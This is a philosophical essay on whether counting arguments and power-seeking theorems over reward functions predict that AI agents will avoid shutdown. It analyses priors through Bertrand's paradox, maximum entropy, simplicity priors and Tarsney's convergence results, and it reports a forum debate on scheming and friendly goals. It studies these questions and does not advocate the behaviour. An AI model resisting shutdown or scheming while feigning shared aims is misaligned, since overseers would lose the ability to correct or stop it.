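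Physicists can face a version of the same difficulty when they explain what we observe by supposing that the universe began in a state that is typical relative to some measure. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, object that a measure gives the sizes of sets but doesn't define what it is for one world to be typical. "Typical" can't mean lying outside every set of measure zero, because every point in a continuous space is in some such set. The philosopher David Albert suggested imagining that God chose the initial state by a genuinely probabilistic procedure. Barrett and colleagues reply that typicality would then depend entirely on the procedure and would not be a property of the state itself.

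Another proposal is that a state is typical if no effective description singles it out as special, a condition known as Martin-Löf randomness. Relative to uniformly distributed rewards, a reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else is atypical, since that short description picks it out. So is every other reward function that a digital computer can store exactly, so no artificial agent has a typical objective in this sense. This is partly an artefact of modelling rewards as real numbers with infinitely many digits. Still, an engineering process may never reach any of the points that make up nearly all of a mathematical space.

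A looser notion of typicality avoids this result, but we have to specify in what respect something is typical. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is very improbable, yet most sequences are typical in having roughly equal numbers of heads and tails. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) therefore recommends asking "Typical with respect to what?" For example, an agent whose highest reward is in room 2 is typical in that it avoids shutdown, but atypical in that it doesn't avoid room 2.

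### What justifies the measure in physics

Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases and other large systems by the motion of their particles. A gas that starts in one corner of a box spreads out, and the explanation is that nearly all the possible arrangements of its particles lead to spreading. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) calls a property typical if

P{x : x has the property} ≥ 1 − ε

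where ε is positive and much smaller than 1. The measure P serves only to make "most" precise, so on this view it is meaningless to say that some set has a typicality of 1/3. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* likewise sees no point in asking what a value of 1/2 would mean. By these standards, the 3/4 at the junction is no typicality claim. It makes sense only as a real probability, and someone has to say where that probability comes from.

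The choice of measure also matters less when the exceptions are very small. If the badly behaved states of a gas have measure 10⁻²⁰, a different measure that triples their weight still gives them only 3 × 10⁻²⁰. At the junction, tripling the probability of the reward functions that favour shutdown raises it from 25% to 75%.

Physicists still need a reason for choosing one measure, and a common reason is that the measure is invariant, meaning that a set of states keeps its size as the system evolves. For a gas, ordinary volume in the space of all the particles' positions and momenta has this property by Liouville's theorem. According to *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis* (2020), this volume is the only measure that every choice of dynamics preserves.

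Outside that setting, different dynamics can call for different measures on the same space. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (Werndl, 2013) compares two rules that repeatedly move a point between 0 and 1. The tent map doubles *x* if it is below 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with 2(1 − *x*). The logistic map replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The uniform measure is invariant for the tent map. For the logistic map, the standard invariant measure has density 1/(π√(*x*(1 − *x*))), which is highest near 0 and 1. The stretch from 0 to 0.1 has size 10% under the first measure and about 20% under the second, so the size of a region depends on the measure as well as the space.

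Invariance alone isn't enough either. In Werndl's example of a system in which no point ever moves, every measure is invariant, including measures under which different things are typical. So she adds premises about how experimenters prepare systems: they lack the precision to hit a set of volume zero, and for any extended region of states, some way of preparing the system might land in it. Given these premises, the standard measure qualifies, and every measure that qualifies assigns size zero to the same sets. The standard measures also have a long record of successful predictions. The case is weaker for the universe as a whole, which no experimenter prepared. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) recounts Roger Penrose's picture of a blind Creator who gives equal likelihood to every initial condition. It notes that this picture relies on the much-criticised principle of indifference,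 which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another.

Reward functions also have symmetries, since any permutation of states maps an orbit onto itself. But no physical process moves an agent's objective around its orbit the way motion takes a gas through its states. Training does change objectives, but it seems a poor candidate for an invariance argument because it tends to take many starting points towards a smaller set of solutions, and so doesn't preserve volume. Once training no longer changes the objective, the situation is like Werndl's motionless system, where every distribution over the end points is invariant.

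Her link to preparation has a better counterpart in training. Training runs with different designs, data and random seeds produce some distribution of outcomes, which researchers can try to measure, but there is no particular reason to expect that distribution to be even across an orbit. Developers aim for particular behaviour and often get something close to it, whereas an experimenter can't aim a gas at one exact microscopic state. No measure over reward functions has a predictive record like the one in physics, either.

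### When the inference works

Let *E* be everything an observer knows about an agent. The observer wants to know the probability, given *E*, that the agent's objective favours some behaviour. Direct inference from *D* gives the right answer when this probability equals the share of *D* that favours it.

One way to secure this is to actually draw the reward function from *D*. If a researcher generates reward functions at random and computes an optimal policy for each, 3/4 is a sound forecast for the next one, at least until the researcher looks at the rewards. The other way is to have a justified symmetry of belief. If nothing in *E* gives the observer more reason to expect the highest reward at shutdown than in room 1, room 2 or room 3, then shutdown gets a probability of 1/4, even if the observer has no opinion about how large the rewards are.

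In either case, someone must state the class and the measure, or there is no *r* to apply to the individual member. The observer must also use all the relevant information. Maria's doctor can't ignore her smoking just because the figures for runners are more reassuring, and someone who knows how developers trained an agent can't ignore that knowledge just because the orbit is easier to count.

The 3/4 depends on treating shutdown and room 1 as interchangeable within one agent's environment, which is easy to confuse with treating the agents themselves as interchangeable. Barrett and colleagues discuss people whose beliefs about a series of trials are exchangeable, meaning that they don't think the order of the trials affects the probabilities. If such a person also knows the long-run frequency of an outcome, then by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's, they must use that frequency as their probability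 for a single trial. This could let us draw a conclusion about the next trained agent from the record of many others, provided that we have no reason to think the next one is different. But it doesn't follow from the agents being interchangeable that shutdown and room 1 are too.

### Helping or robbing a pedestrian

Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour from shuffled rewards and calls permuted values "motivationally inert". They would matter if the agent could easily have had them, but he uses himself as an example to show that this needn't be true. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who likes robbing and hates helping. A few people may be like that, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have been one of them.

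Thorstad then adds more crimes. Suppose that he could also blackmail or murder her, and that he values the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange these values, 18 give the highest value to a crime, exactly as at the junction. With 99 possible crimes, the share would be 99%. It would be absurd to conclude that Thorstad was almost certain to become a criminal, or that he became more likely to as the list got longer.

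This is a good objection to treating a count of permutations as a measure of how easily an agent could have turned out differently. But much of the example's force comes from our knowledge that most people would sooner help an old lady than murder her, so we were never ignorant about which value went with which outcome. Suppose instead that a stranger faces four unmarked buttons. We know that she values the four results at 1, −100, −150 and −500 and that she knows which button does what, but we don't know this ourselves. It is then reasonable to give each button a 1/4 probability of being the one she presses. This doesn't assume that she could easily have had other values, because the 1/4 describes our ignorance. The reply to Thorstad therefore succeeds for an observer who is this ignorant about an agent.

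Even this observer has to decide which possibilities to treat alike. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that most reward functions favour entering it. One could object that a sophisticated agent would value all the dreams about equally. That seems right, but it relies on knowledge of the agent's values, and we would then have to ask whether the agent also values the rooms about equally.

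People who ask whether an AI system will resist shutdown usually know something about what its developers wanted and how they trained it, unlike someone watching a stranger face four unmarked buttons. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, when we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make. He accepts that someone might claim that choosing a good reward function is hard, but insists that they would have to argue for it.

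Suppose we learn that developers rewarded an agent for stopping on request. Shutdown and room 1 are then no longer symmetric, so we lose our reason for giving equal probability to an arrangement and its swapped partner. In Pollock's terms, this information is an undercutting defeater. It removes the support for the 3/4 without establishing that the agent will shut down, because an agent can learn to do something other than what its training rewarded, as when the agent rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys.

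How much the probability then changes depends on how training fails. Suppose that training gives the agent the intended preference for shutdown 95% of the time, and that otherwise the agent ends up preferring one of the rooms. The probability that it avoids shutdown is 5% whether there are three rooms or 300, because adding rooms only divides that 5% among more of them. The same applies to the crimes in Thorstad's example, because whatever keeps him from robbing the old lady also keeps him from blackmailing her, and would keep him from crimes he has never considered.

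Suppose instead that each room has its own independent 1% chance of becoming more attractive to the agent than shutdown. With three rooms, the probability that at least one becomes more attractive is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With 300 rooms, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Under this assumption, the number of alternatives matters a great deal, and the intuition behind the counting argument is roughly right.

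Thorstad expects advanced systems to resemble the first case, because they will be capable of moral learning and won't need perfect training data to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That is plausible for a system that has learned a general preference for deferring to people, but less plausible for one that has picked up separate habits in separate situations. We can't tell from the count of permutations which kind of system we have.

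Knowledge of training may also break only part of the symmetry. It can give an observer a reason to treat shutdown differently from the three rooms but no reason to treat the rooms differently from one another, so any remaining probability of avoiding shutdown is split evenly among the rooms. Similarly, an observer may have no idea how the agent ranks outcomes that never came up in training and don't clearly resemble anything that did. The observer can reasonably treat those outcomes alike until there is evidence about how the training method generalises.

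## Why is there no canonical measure over reward functions?

The principle of indifference gives alternatives equal probability when we know of no reason to favour one of them. It works well for dice because, as Norton explains in *Problems for Probability*, we make them perfect cubes and roll them vigorously, and this physical set-up justifies the equal probabilities. Reward functions don't come divided into obvious alternatives like the faces of a die. We have to decide what the alternatives are before we can treat them equally, and different decisions give different probabilities.

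### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its three corners on the circle. A chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is chosen at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- We could start from one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that a corner sits there. The chord can leave at any angle from 0 to 180 degrees to the tangent, and it is longer than a side if it falls within the 60 degrees inside the corner. If all angles are equally probable, the answer is 1/3.
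- We could pick a radius, pick a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out. If all points on the radius are equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
- We could pick the chord's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. If all equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

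Each of Bertrand's methods treats every direction alike, but they differ in how they distribute *r*, the distance from the centre of the circle to the middle of the chord. If the circle has radius 1, picking a point on a radius makes *r* uniform, whereas picking a midpoint from the whole area makes *r*² uniform. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference here requires only that rotating the circle leaves the distribution unchanged, and for any number *p* from 0 to 1, some distribution meets this requirement and gives *p* as the answer.

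In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel identifies two strategies for escaping the paradox. One is to say that Bertrand treated several questions, each with its own answer, as if they were one. The other is to argue that only one reading of his question is right. The first strategy may satisfy a mathematician, but someone who wants a forecast about an agent still has to know which question to ask.

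### Two goals and one weight

The same thing happens with a very simple family of reward functions. Suppose an agent's reward function gives weight *w* to progress on its task and weight 1 − *w* to obeying people. The agent receives an order to stop. Ignoring the order would gain it 1 unit of progress and lose it 9 units of obedience, so it ignores the order if *w* > 9(1 − *w*), that is, if *w* > 0.9.

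We have no idea what the weight *w* is, so we might make it uniform between 0 and 1. The probability of disobedience is then 10%. But we might instead make *w*² uniform, and since *w* exceeds 0.9 exactly when *w*² exceeds 0.81, the probability is then 19%. Bertrand's answers of 1/2 and 1/4 differ for the same reason, since the first makes a distance uniform and the second makes its square uniform.

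We can also use powers higher than the square. If *w*^k is uniform, the probability is 1 − 0.9^k, which is about 52% when *k* is 7 and approaches 1 as *k* grows. Most people would find *w* more natural than *w*^7 because of how people write formulas, and no one has offered a reason why training should depend on that convention.

### Infinite ranges and infinite dimensions

A weight between 0 and 1 can at least have a uniform distribution, but no uniform probability distribution exists for a reward that can be any real number. Such a distribution would have to give the same probability to the interval from 0 to 1, the interval from 1 to 2, and so on. These probabilities must add up to 1, but their sum is infinite if each is positive and zero if each is zero.

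One way round this is to draw rewards uniformly between 0 and *M* and let *M* grow. At the junction, only the ranking of the four rewards matters, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4 for every *M*. Other choices depend on more than the ranking. Suppose an agent can either shut down or try for a room, and that an attempt succeeds half the time and otherwise earns nothing. The agent should try only if the room's reward is more than twice shutdown's. This has probability 1/4 if both rewards range from 0 to *M*, but 1/2 if the room's reward can go up to 2*M*. Both probabilities stay the same however large *M* becomes, so letting *M* grow doesn't help us choose between them.

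The problem is deeper when there are infinitely many states, because a space with infinitely many dimensions has no counterpart of volume. With *n* states, we can at least compare bounded regions of the space of reward functions by volume. We can't do this for a robot whose position varies continuously, because a reward function over its possible positions contains infinitely many numbers.

Volume doesn't change when we move a region without altering its shape. In a space with infinitely many perpendicular axes, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many balls of radius 1/4, one centred half a unit along each axis from the large ball's centre. The small balls don't overlap, because their centres are about 0.71 apart. We can move any of them onto any other, so they all have the same volume. If that volume is above zero, the large ball has infinite volume. If it is zero, then in the spaces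 people normally use, the whole space has volume zero too, because countably many small balls cover it.

Probability distributions over such spaces do exist. A Gaussian process, for example, generates random curves, and a researcher could use one to generate reward functions. But the researcher would have to choose how quickly the reward tends to vary from place to place, and there is no uniform distribution to use as a neutral default.

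### Different functions, same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by 10 makes no difference to what an optimal agent does. Neither does adding 5 to every reward, which raises the value of every policy by 5/(1 − γ). A less obvious change, potential-based shaping, has the same harmless effect. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, and whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

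to its reward. The first move adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second adds γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), discounted by γ, so the two terms in Φ(*s*₁) cancel. The same thing happens at every later step, and over an endless run only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. Every policy that starts from *s*₀ changes in value by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

The resulting function can look very different from the original. At the junction, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in room 1 and 0 everywhere else. The agent now gets a bonus of 9 for entering room 1 and a penalty of 1 for each step it stays there. Discounted back to the moment of entry, the penalties total 9 and cancel the bonus. The agent therefore behaves just as it did before, though someone who saw the bonus might conclude that it especially liked room 1. An observer like the one Turner and colleagues imagine, who doesn't know the exact form of the shaping,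 can still predict the agent's choices if the shaping is of this kind.

We therefore have to decide whether to measure reward functions or classes of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. At the junction, the agent's behaviour depends only on which end states have the highest reward, counting ties. There are 15 possible sets of highest-reward states, because each of the four states can be in or out and at least one must be in. Shutdown is absent from 7 of them. If each class has equal probability, the agent strictly prefers to avoid shutdown with probability 7/15, which is less than half. Independent draws from a continuous distribution gave 3/4, because ties then have probability zero. (An agent that breaks ties evenly still shuts down with probability 1/4 under either measure, by symmetry.) Anyone who rejects the measure over classes because it gives a four-way tie as much weight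 as shutdown alone having the highest reward is relying on a belief about what agents are like.

We can also keep one representative function from each class, but there are several ways to choose it. The agent with two goals from the earlier example puts weight *a* on progress and weight *b* on obedience. Only the ratio of the weights affects its behaviour, and it disobeys if *a* is more than 9 times *b*. If we scale the weights so that they add up to 1, we get back to *w* and a probability of 10%. If we scale them so that their squares add up to 1, they lie on a quarter of a circle, and the agent disobeys with probability 7% if all points on this arc are equally probable. If we don't scale them at all, and draw *a* and *b* independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/18, or 5.6%.

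### How many states does a room contain?

The junction's three rooms are a modelling choice. A modeller who saw no important difference between the rooms would represent them as a single "still running" state, and shutdown would then be best with probability 1/2. Another modeller might divide each room into four corners and let the agent settle in any of them, which would give 13 end states and make shutdown best with probability 1/13.

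| How the modeller describes the junction | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| Shutdown and one merged room | 1/2 |
| Shutdown and three rooms | 1/4 |
| Shutdown and three rooms with four corners each | 1/13 |

All three describe the same building. We could instead divide shutdown into several states. If the agent can leave any of four final messages on its screen as it switches off, four of the seven end states are shutdowns.

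Published examples involve decisions like this too. In the Pac-Man environment that Turner and colleagues describe, the "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the game. A death in one corner of the maze is therefore a different end state from a death in another, and some of the many alternatives to dying immediately are later deaths. Replacing all these screens with one blank screen would remove thousands of end states without changing how anyone plays.

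Counting only real differences between states doesn't settle the matter. The corners of a room are different places, and a shutdown at noon is a different event from a shutdown a minute later, but these differences matter only if the agent's objective could reward them differently. The prior was supposed to describe our uncertainty about that, so we can't choose the states separately from how rewards vary across them. If the four corners of a room always have the same reward, the 13 states behave like 4 and the answer returns to 1/4. If their rewards are merely similar, the answer will usually fall between 1/13 and 1/4.

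Thorstad uses this freedom to construct Dreamland, a network of harmless states that takes the place of shutdown. Suppose 27 dreams replace shutdown at the junction and the agent can settle in any of them. With independent rewards, the best of the 30 end states is a dream with probability 90%. Thorstad argues that if defenders of the theorems accept this forecast, developers can remove the danger just by teaching their agents about Dreamland. If defenders reply that an agent would value the dreams much alike, then the number of states in a region is a poor guide to behaviour, and the model's representation of shutdown as a single state means little.

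Defenders do have a principled reason for counting shutdown only once. The theorems count the options an agent can choose between, not states. An agent in Dreamland can still choose among dreams, but an agent that has shut down can't influence anything, so shutdown is one option however many ways the world might go afterwards.

That answer doesn't restore the probability of 1/4, though. If the agent's objective covers what happens in the world after it shuts down, the value of shutdown is an average over those later states. Suppose there are very many such states, the world spends about equal time in each, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then worth almost exactly 1/2 per step, and it beats all three rooms with probability (1/2)³, or 1/8. The answer also doesn't specify how finely to divide the options of an agent that stays on.

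### Maximum entropy

Statisticians have proposed several rules for selecting one prior from these candidates. The maximum-entropy rule selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know, where spread is measured by entropy, −∫ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) d*x* for a density *p*. If we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rule gives independent uniform rewards, which is why Turner and colleagues call this the maximum-entropy distribution. If we know only that rewards can't be negative and have a certain average, it gives independent exponential distributions, in which small rewards are common and there is no upper limit. So the rule can handle unbounded rewards if we supply a constraint such as the average.

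The choice of constraint can double the probability that shutdown is the best option, even with no new information about the agent. When shutdown's value was an average over many later states, that probability was 1/8 under uniform rewards. Under exponential rewards, each of the three rooms falls below the average with probability 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, and all three do with probability about 25%.

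Entropy also depends on which variable we use. Maximizing the entropy of *w* makes *w* uniform, while maximizing the entropy of *w*² makes *w*² uniform instead. The usual fix is to measure how spread out a distribution is relative to a background measure. This gives consistent answers, but someone has to choose the background measure, which is the problem we started with.

A spread-out prior also involves many assumptions about what an agent values. Suppose an environment has 100 states that form 50 pairs of near-duplicates, such as the same room with a lamp an inch further to the left. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the two rewards in a pair differ by less than 0.1 with probability 0.19. The probability that this is true of all 50 pairs is 0.19⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶. An observer with this prior is practically certain that the agent will sometimes care a lot about a difference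 as trivial as moving a lamp an inch. Hardly anyone believes this about real agents, which is why it seems natural to say that an agent would value all the dreams in Dreamland alike.

### Symmetry and thrown straws

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's problem had a single right answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) starts from the consistency principle that we must assign the same probabilities in two problems if we have the same knowledge in both. Bertrand didn't mention the size or position of the circle, so if his question has a definite answer, that answer can't change when someone makes the circle slightly smaller or moves it slightly to one side.

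Jaynes pictures long straws landing at random on a circle of radius *R* drawn on the floor. Because the direction we face makes no difference, the density of midpoints can depend only on their distance *r* from the centre. To use the circle's size, he draws a smaller circle inside the first, so that any straw that crosses the smaller circle also crosses the larger. The two problems look the same apart from their scale, and this forces the density of midpoints per unit of area to have the form

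f(r) = q·r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

where *q* is some positive number. Under this formula a chord is longer than a side of the triangle with probability (1/2)^q. Bertrand's method of random angles doesn't fit the formula, which rules it out. Setting *q* to 1 gives 1/2, and setting it to 2 gives 1/4. Finally, Jaynes moves the circle sideways and requires that the same straws produce the same distribution of chords. Only *q* = 1 satisfies this, so the answer is 1/2. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle, and the 128 that landed across it matched the prediction very closely.

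Drory (2015) showed in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that the three symmetries don't pick out one answer, although for decades many people took the result above as proof that they do. In one of his examples, a pointed stick stands upright on the edge of a circle and then falls. It can make a chord in two circles at once only if both pass through the point where it stands, so moving the circle can only mean rotating it around that point. If this rotation must make no difference, all angles are equally likely and the answer is 1/3. When Drory tried it, the stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were longer than a side of the triangle. He also derives 1/4 from the same three symmetries for another way of selecting chords. He concludes that the method is useful for working out a distribution once we know how someone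 selects the chord, but that it can't replace this knowledge.

Jaynes had conceded something similar when he wrote that a precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any distribution of chords. His prediction holds for people who lack the skill to favour one small patch of floor over the patch beside it, whereas developers do aim for particular behaviour.

Symmetry can still rule out some priors over reward functions. If we have no reason to distinguish the agent's two goals, our prior shouldn't change when we swap them. This excludes the prior that makes *w*² uniform, because it gives *w* a 19% chance of being above 0.9 and only a 1% chance of being below 0.1. But the priors that gave 10%, 7% and 5.6% are all unchanged by the swap. To choose between them, we could add another symmetry. The units of progress and obedience are arbitrary, so perhaps doubling one of them shouldn't change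 the prior either. Then the ratio of *a* to *b* must be as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on forever, and no probability distribution can satisfy that.

### Short descriptions

Another proposal is to favour simple goals. A simplicity prior gives a reward function a weight of 2^(−K), where *K* is the length in bits of its shortest description in some programming language. This applies indifference to programs instead of goals. In a language where no program is the beginning of another, tossing a coin for each bit produces a particular *K*-bit program with probability 2^(−K). The weights add up to at most 1, even over infinitely many functions, so the prior still works when rewards have no upper limit or there are infinitely many states.

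Simplicity priors can also keep the probability that shutdown is best at 1/4 when each room is divided into four corners. Specifying one corner of room 1 takes two more bits than specifying room 1 itself, so each corner gets a quarter of the room's weight, and the four corners together have the same weight the room had. This works because descriptions in the chosen language specify the room first and then the corner. If the language instead gives all 13 places labels of equal length, the probability is 1/13 again.

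For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. With enough data, that difference hardly matters. But we may want to use the prior when we have almost no evidence about an agent's goal, and a difference of only 20 bits, the length of two and a half characters of ordinary text, changes a weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

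At the junction, suppose one language uses the same number of bits to describe a preference for each of the four end states. Shutdown then has probability 1/4. In a second language, the description of the preference for shutdown is 20 bits shorter than the others, and the probability of shutdown rises above 99.999%. In a third, it is 20 bits longer, and the probability falls to about one in three million.

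Some defenders of counting arguments about AI say that they never meant equal volumes, and that the serious versions of the argument have always been about complexity, measured in bits. That is a better position than indifference over reward functions, but it makes the number of reward functions matter much less, since a single short description can outweigh a million long ones. It also needs some reason to think that training tends to find what is short in the chosen language, and whether it does depends on the inductive bias of neural networks.

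### Starting from causes

The philosopher Michael Huemer offers a "partial solution" to the paradoxes in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). He applies indifference only to the variables that come first in the order of explanation. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's sides are no longer than six inches is 1/2 if we treat all lengths as equally likely, but 1/4 if we treat all face areas as equally likely. If the length of a cube's sides explains the area of its faces and not the other way round, Huemer's rule gives 1/2.

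Huemer was mainly interested in the problem of induction, which is why past observations are evidence about future ones. His popular version of the paper, *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, begins with someone who has observed several honey badgers, all of them mean. If we give the same probability to every possible sequence of mean and gentle badgers, the next badger has a 50% chance of being mean, however many mean ones we have met. If we instead put a uniform prior on the unknown underlying chance that a badger is mean, the probability that the next one is mean after *n* mean badgers is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten. The underlying chance is the better place to start because it helps to explain the sequence.

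A prior with independent rewards resembles the first of these approaches. Under it, learning the rewards of 99 states would not change what we believe about the hundredth. But we usually expect what a trained agent values in familiar situations to be evidence of what it will value in similar ones.

Huemer's rule also raises doubts about being indifferent over goals at all, because an agent's goal is itself explained by its architecture, training data, training reward and the initial settings of its network. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rely on this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They respond to the argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, which pretend to share our aims while planning to gain power, because more possible goals would lead to scheming than wouldn't. They reply that this argument misapplies the principle of indifference, and that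 Huemer's rule, which they consider the best solution to the principle's paradoxes, forbids applying it to an AI's goals.

This is a strong objection to giving all goals equal probability. But if we assign probabilities to the causes of those goals instead, we have little need for indifference. Developers normally draw a network's initial settings from a distribution they have chosen, so we can look it up. They also choose the data and the training reward deliberately, so it would be unreasonable to treat all possible datasets as equally probable. The difficult step is working out which goals these causes produce, and Huemer's rule doesn't help with that. The order of explanation can also be unclear. For example, whether a random chord's ends explain its midpoint or the reverse depends on how someone drew it.

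### A debate about friendly goals

In 2026, contributors to an online forum argued about what Bertrand's paradox means for predictions about AI. The debate began with a criticism of the familiar argument that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of a vast space, so an AI will probably end up with some other goal unless training strongly favours the safe ones. The critic replied that "random" has no meaning until we say how the sampling works. Counting goals means projecting a very complicated system onto a much simpler space, and a projection can distort sizes. For example, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, though Africa is about 14 times larger.

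A commenter objected that the problem remains even if we don't know which space is the right one, because friendly goals occupy a small share of almost any space we might reasonably choose. To give them a large share, we would have to build a lot of specific information about human values into the measure. The commenter imagined setting every parameter of an enormous neural network at random. A few of the resulting networks would be superintelligent, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

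The critic answered that this is itself a counting argument, since "almost any space" has no more meaning than "most goals" until we have a measure over spaces. The critic also argued by analogy with biology that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. We don't know how hard it is to design a training process that produces friendliness as reliably.

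This answer doesn't fully address the commenter's objection. The commenter is right that we don't need a measure over measures to see that a prior giving 50% to one narrowly described goal needs special justification, and that some conclusions hold across a wide range of measures. But a high prior on any narrowly described trait needs the same justification. Under nearly every measure that doesn't specifically favor English, only a minute fraction of large networks can write a grammatical English sentence, yet today's language models do so routinely because developers trained them on English text. We can infer from the small fraction how much training has to achieve, but we need other evidence to judge whether it will.

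Developers can check a model's grammar much more easily than its goals. That may well be the most important difference between the two cases, but it concerns what training can detect and correct, and we can't find it by measuring the space of goals.

By the end, the two disagreed less. The critic accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. The commenter gave made-up figures to illustrate the chance of friendliness: astronomically small for a random network, about 20% for one built on a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. They still disagreed about how to express their remaining ignorance. The commenter argued that anyone who would accept a bet on how AI turns out must have some probability in mind. The critic preferred to refuse bets at close to even odds rather than commit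 to a single number.

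## What can be concluded without choosing a single prior?

Some forecasts are the same under every prior in a large class. At the junction, any distribution that treats the four end states alike gives shutdown a probability of 1/4, so an observer who accepts that symmetry needn't choose among them. Tarsney and Gallow have each worked out how much more can be learned this way. An observer can also keep several conflicting priors, update all of them, and act on the conclusions they still share.

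### A random agent

Tarsney models a choice as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some forks and chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a definite probability, and decision theorists call this list of probabilities a lottery. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and picks the option that offers the lottery with the highest expected utility.

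A random agent draws its utilities from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so it treats all outcomes alike.
- It is regular, which means that every region of the space of utility functions with a positive volume has a positive probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform. The agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no real goals.

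Under these conditions, the utilities can still be correlated, and most of them can be close to 0 or close to 1. A ranking of options is *weakly* convergent if, under every distribution that meets the conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher under all these distributions, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher with probability 1 under all of them.

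### Four ways to have more power

Suppose door A leads to rooms 1, 2 and 3, while door B leads only to rooms 1 and 2. Door A offers every lottery that door B offers, and others too. Tarsney calls this inclusion, and it is his simplest definition of having more power.

Inclusion is strictly convergent. No agent can strictly prefer B, because its favourite lottery behind B is also available behind A. To show that some agents strictly prefer A, we pick a lottery that only A offers. The lotteries behind B form a convex set (any mixture of two of them is also in the set), because the agent can randomise between plans. The set also includes its boundary, so we can fit a plane between it and the lottery we picked. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives us a utility function under which that lottery beats everything behind B by some margin δ.

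If we change each utility by less than δ/2, that lottery is still ahead. The utility functions that strictly favour A therefore fill a region with positive volume, and regularity gives this region a positive probability. An agent that strictly prefers A with probability *q*, and is otherwise indifferent, chooses A with probability

q + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + q/2

which is more than 1/2. If ties between rooms have probability zero, room 3 is best a third of the time, so the agent chooses door A with probability 2/3.

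A stricter definition, interiority, requires that the more powerful option let the agent adjust any lottery from the weaker option a little in every direction. Suppose one button produces each of three outcomes with probability 1/3. Another does the same but lets the agent move up to five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent values all three outcomes equally, it can gain by moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it will certainly choose the adjustable button. The general proof uses the same kind of adjustment to improve on the agent's favourite lottery from the weaker option. Every such agent gains from the improvement, so each would also accept some small risk to get it.

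Neither definition can compare shutdown with door B, because door B doesn't offer shutdown. Tarsney's two remaining definitions let us swap outcomes before making the comparison, much as the orbit theorems do.

| Definition of more power | What the stronger option offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the weaker option's lotteries, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | All the weaker option's lotteries, with room to adjust each in every direction | Absolute |
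| Permuted inclusion | A rearranged copy of the weaker option's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A rearranged copy, with room to adjust each lottery in every direction | Strict |

Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent because extra lotteries don't always attract extra agents. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down, so going down gives more power. But an agent goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and it is equally likely to prefer outcome 1. The second lottery doesn't make going down more likely, because it is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

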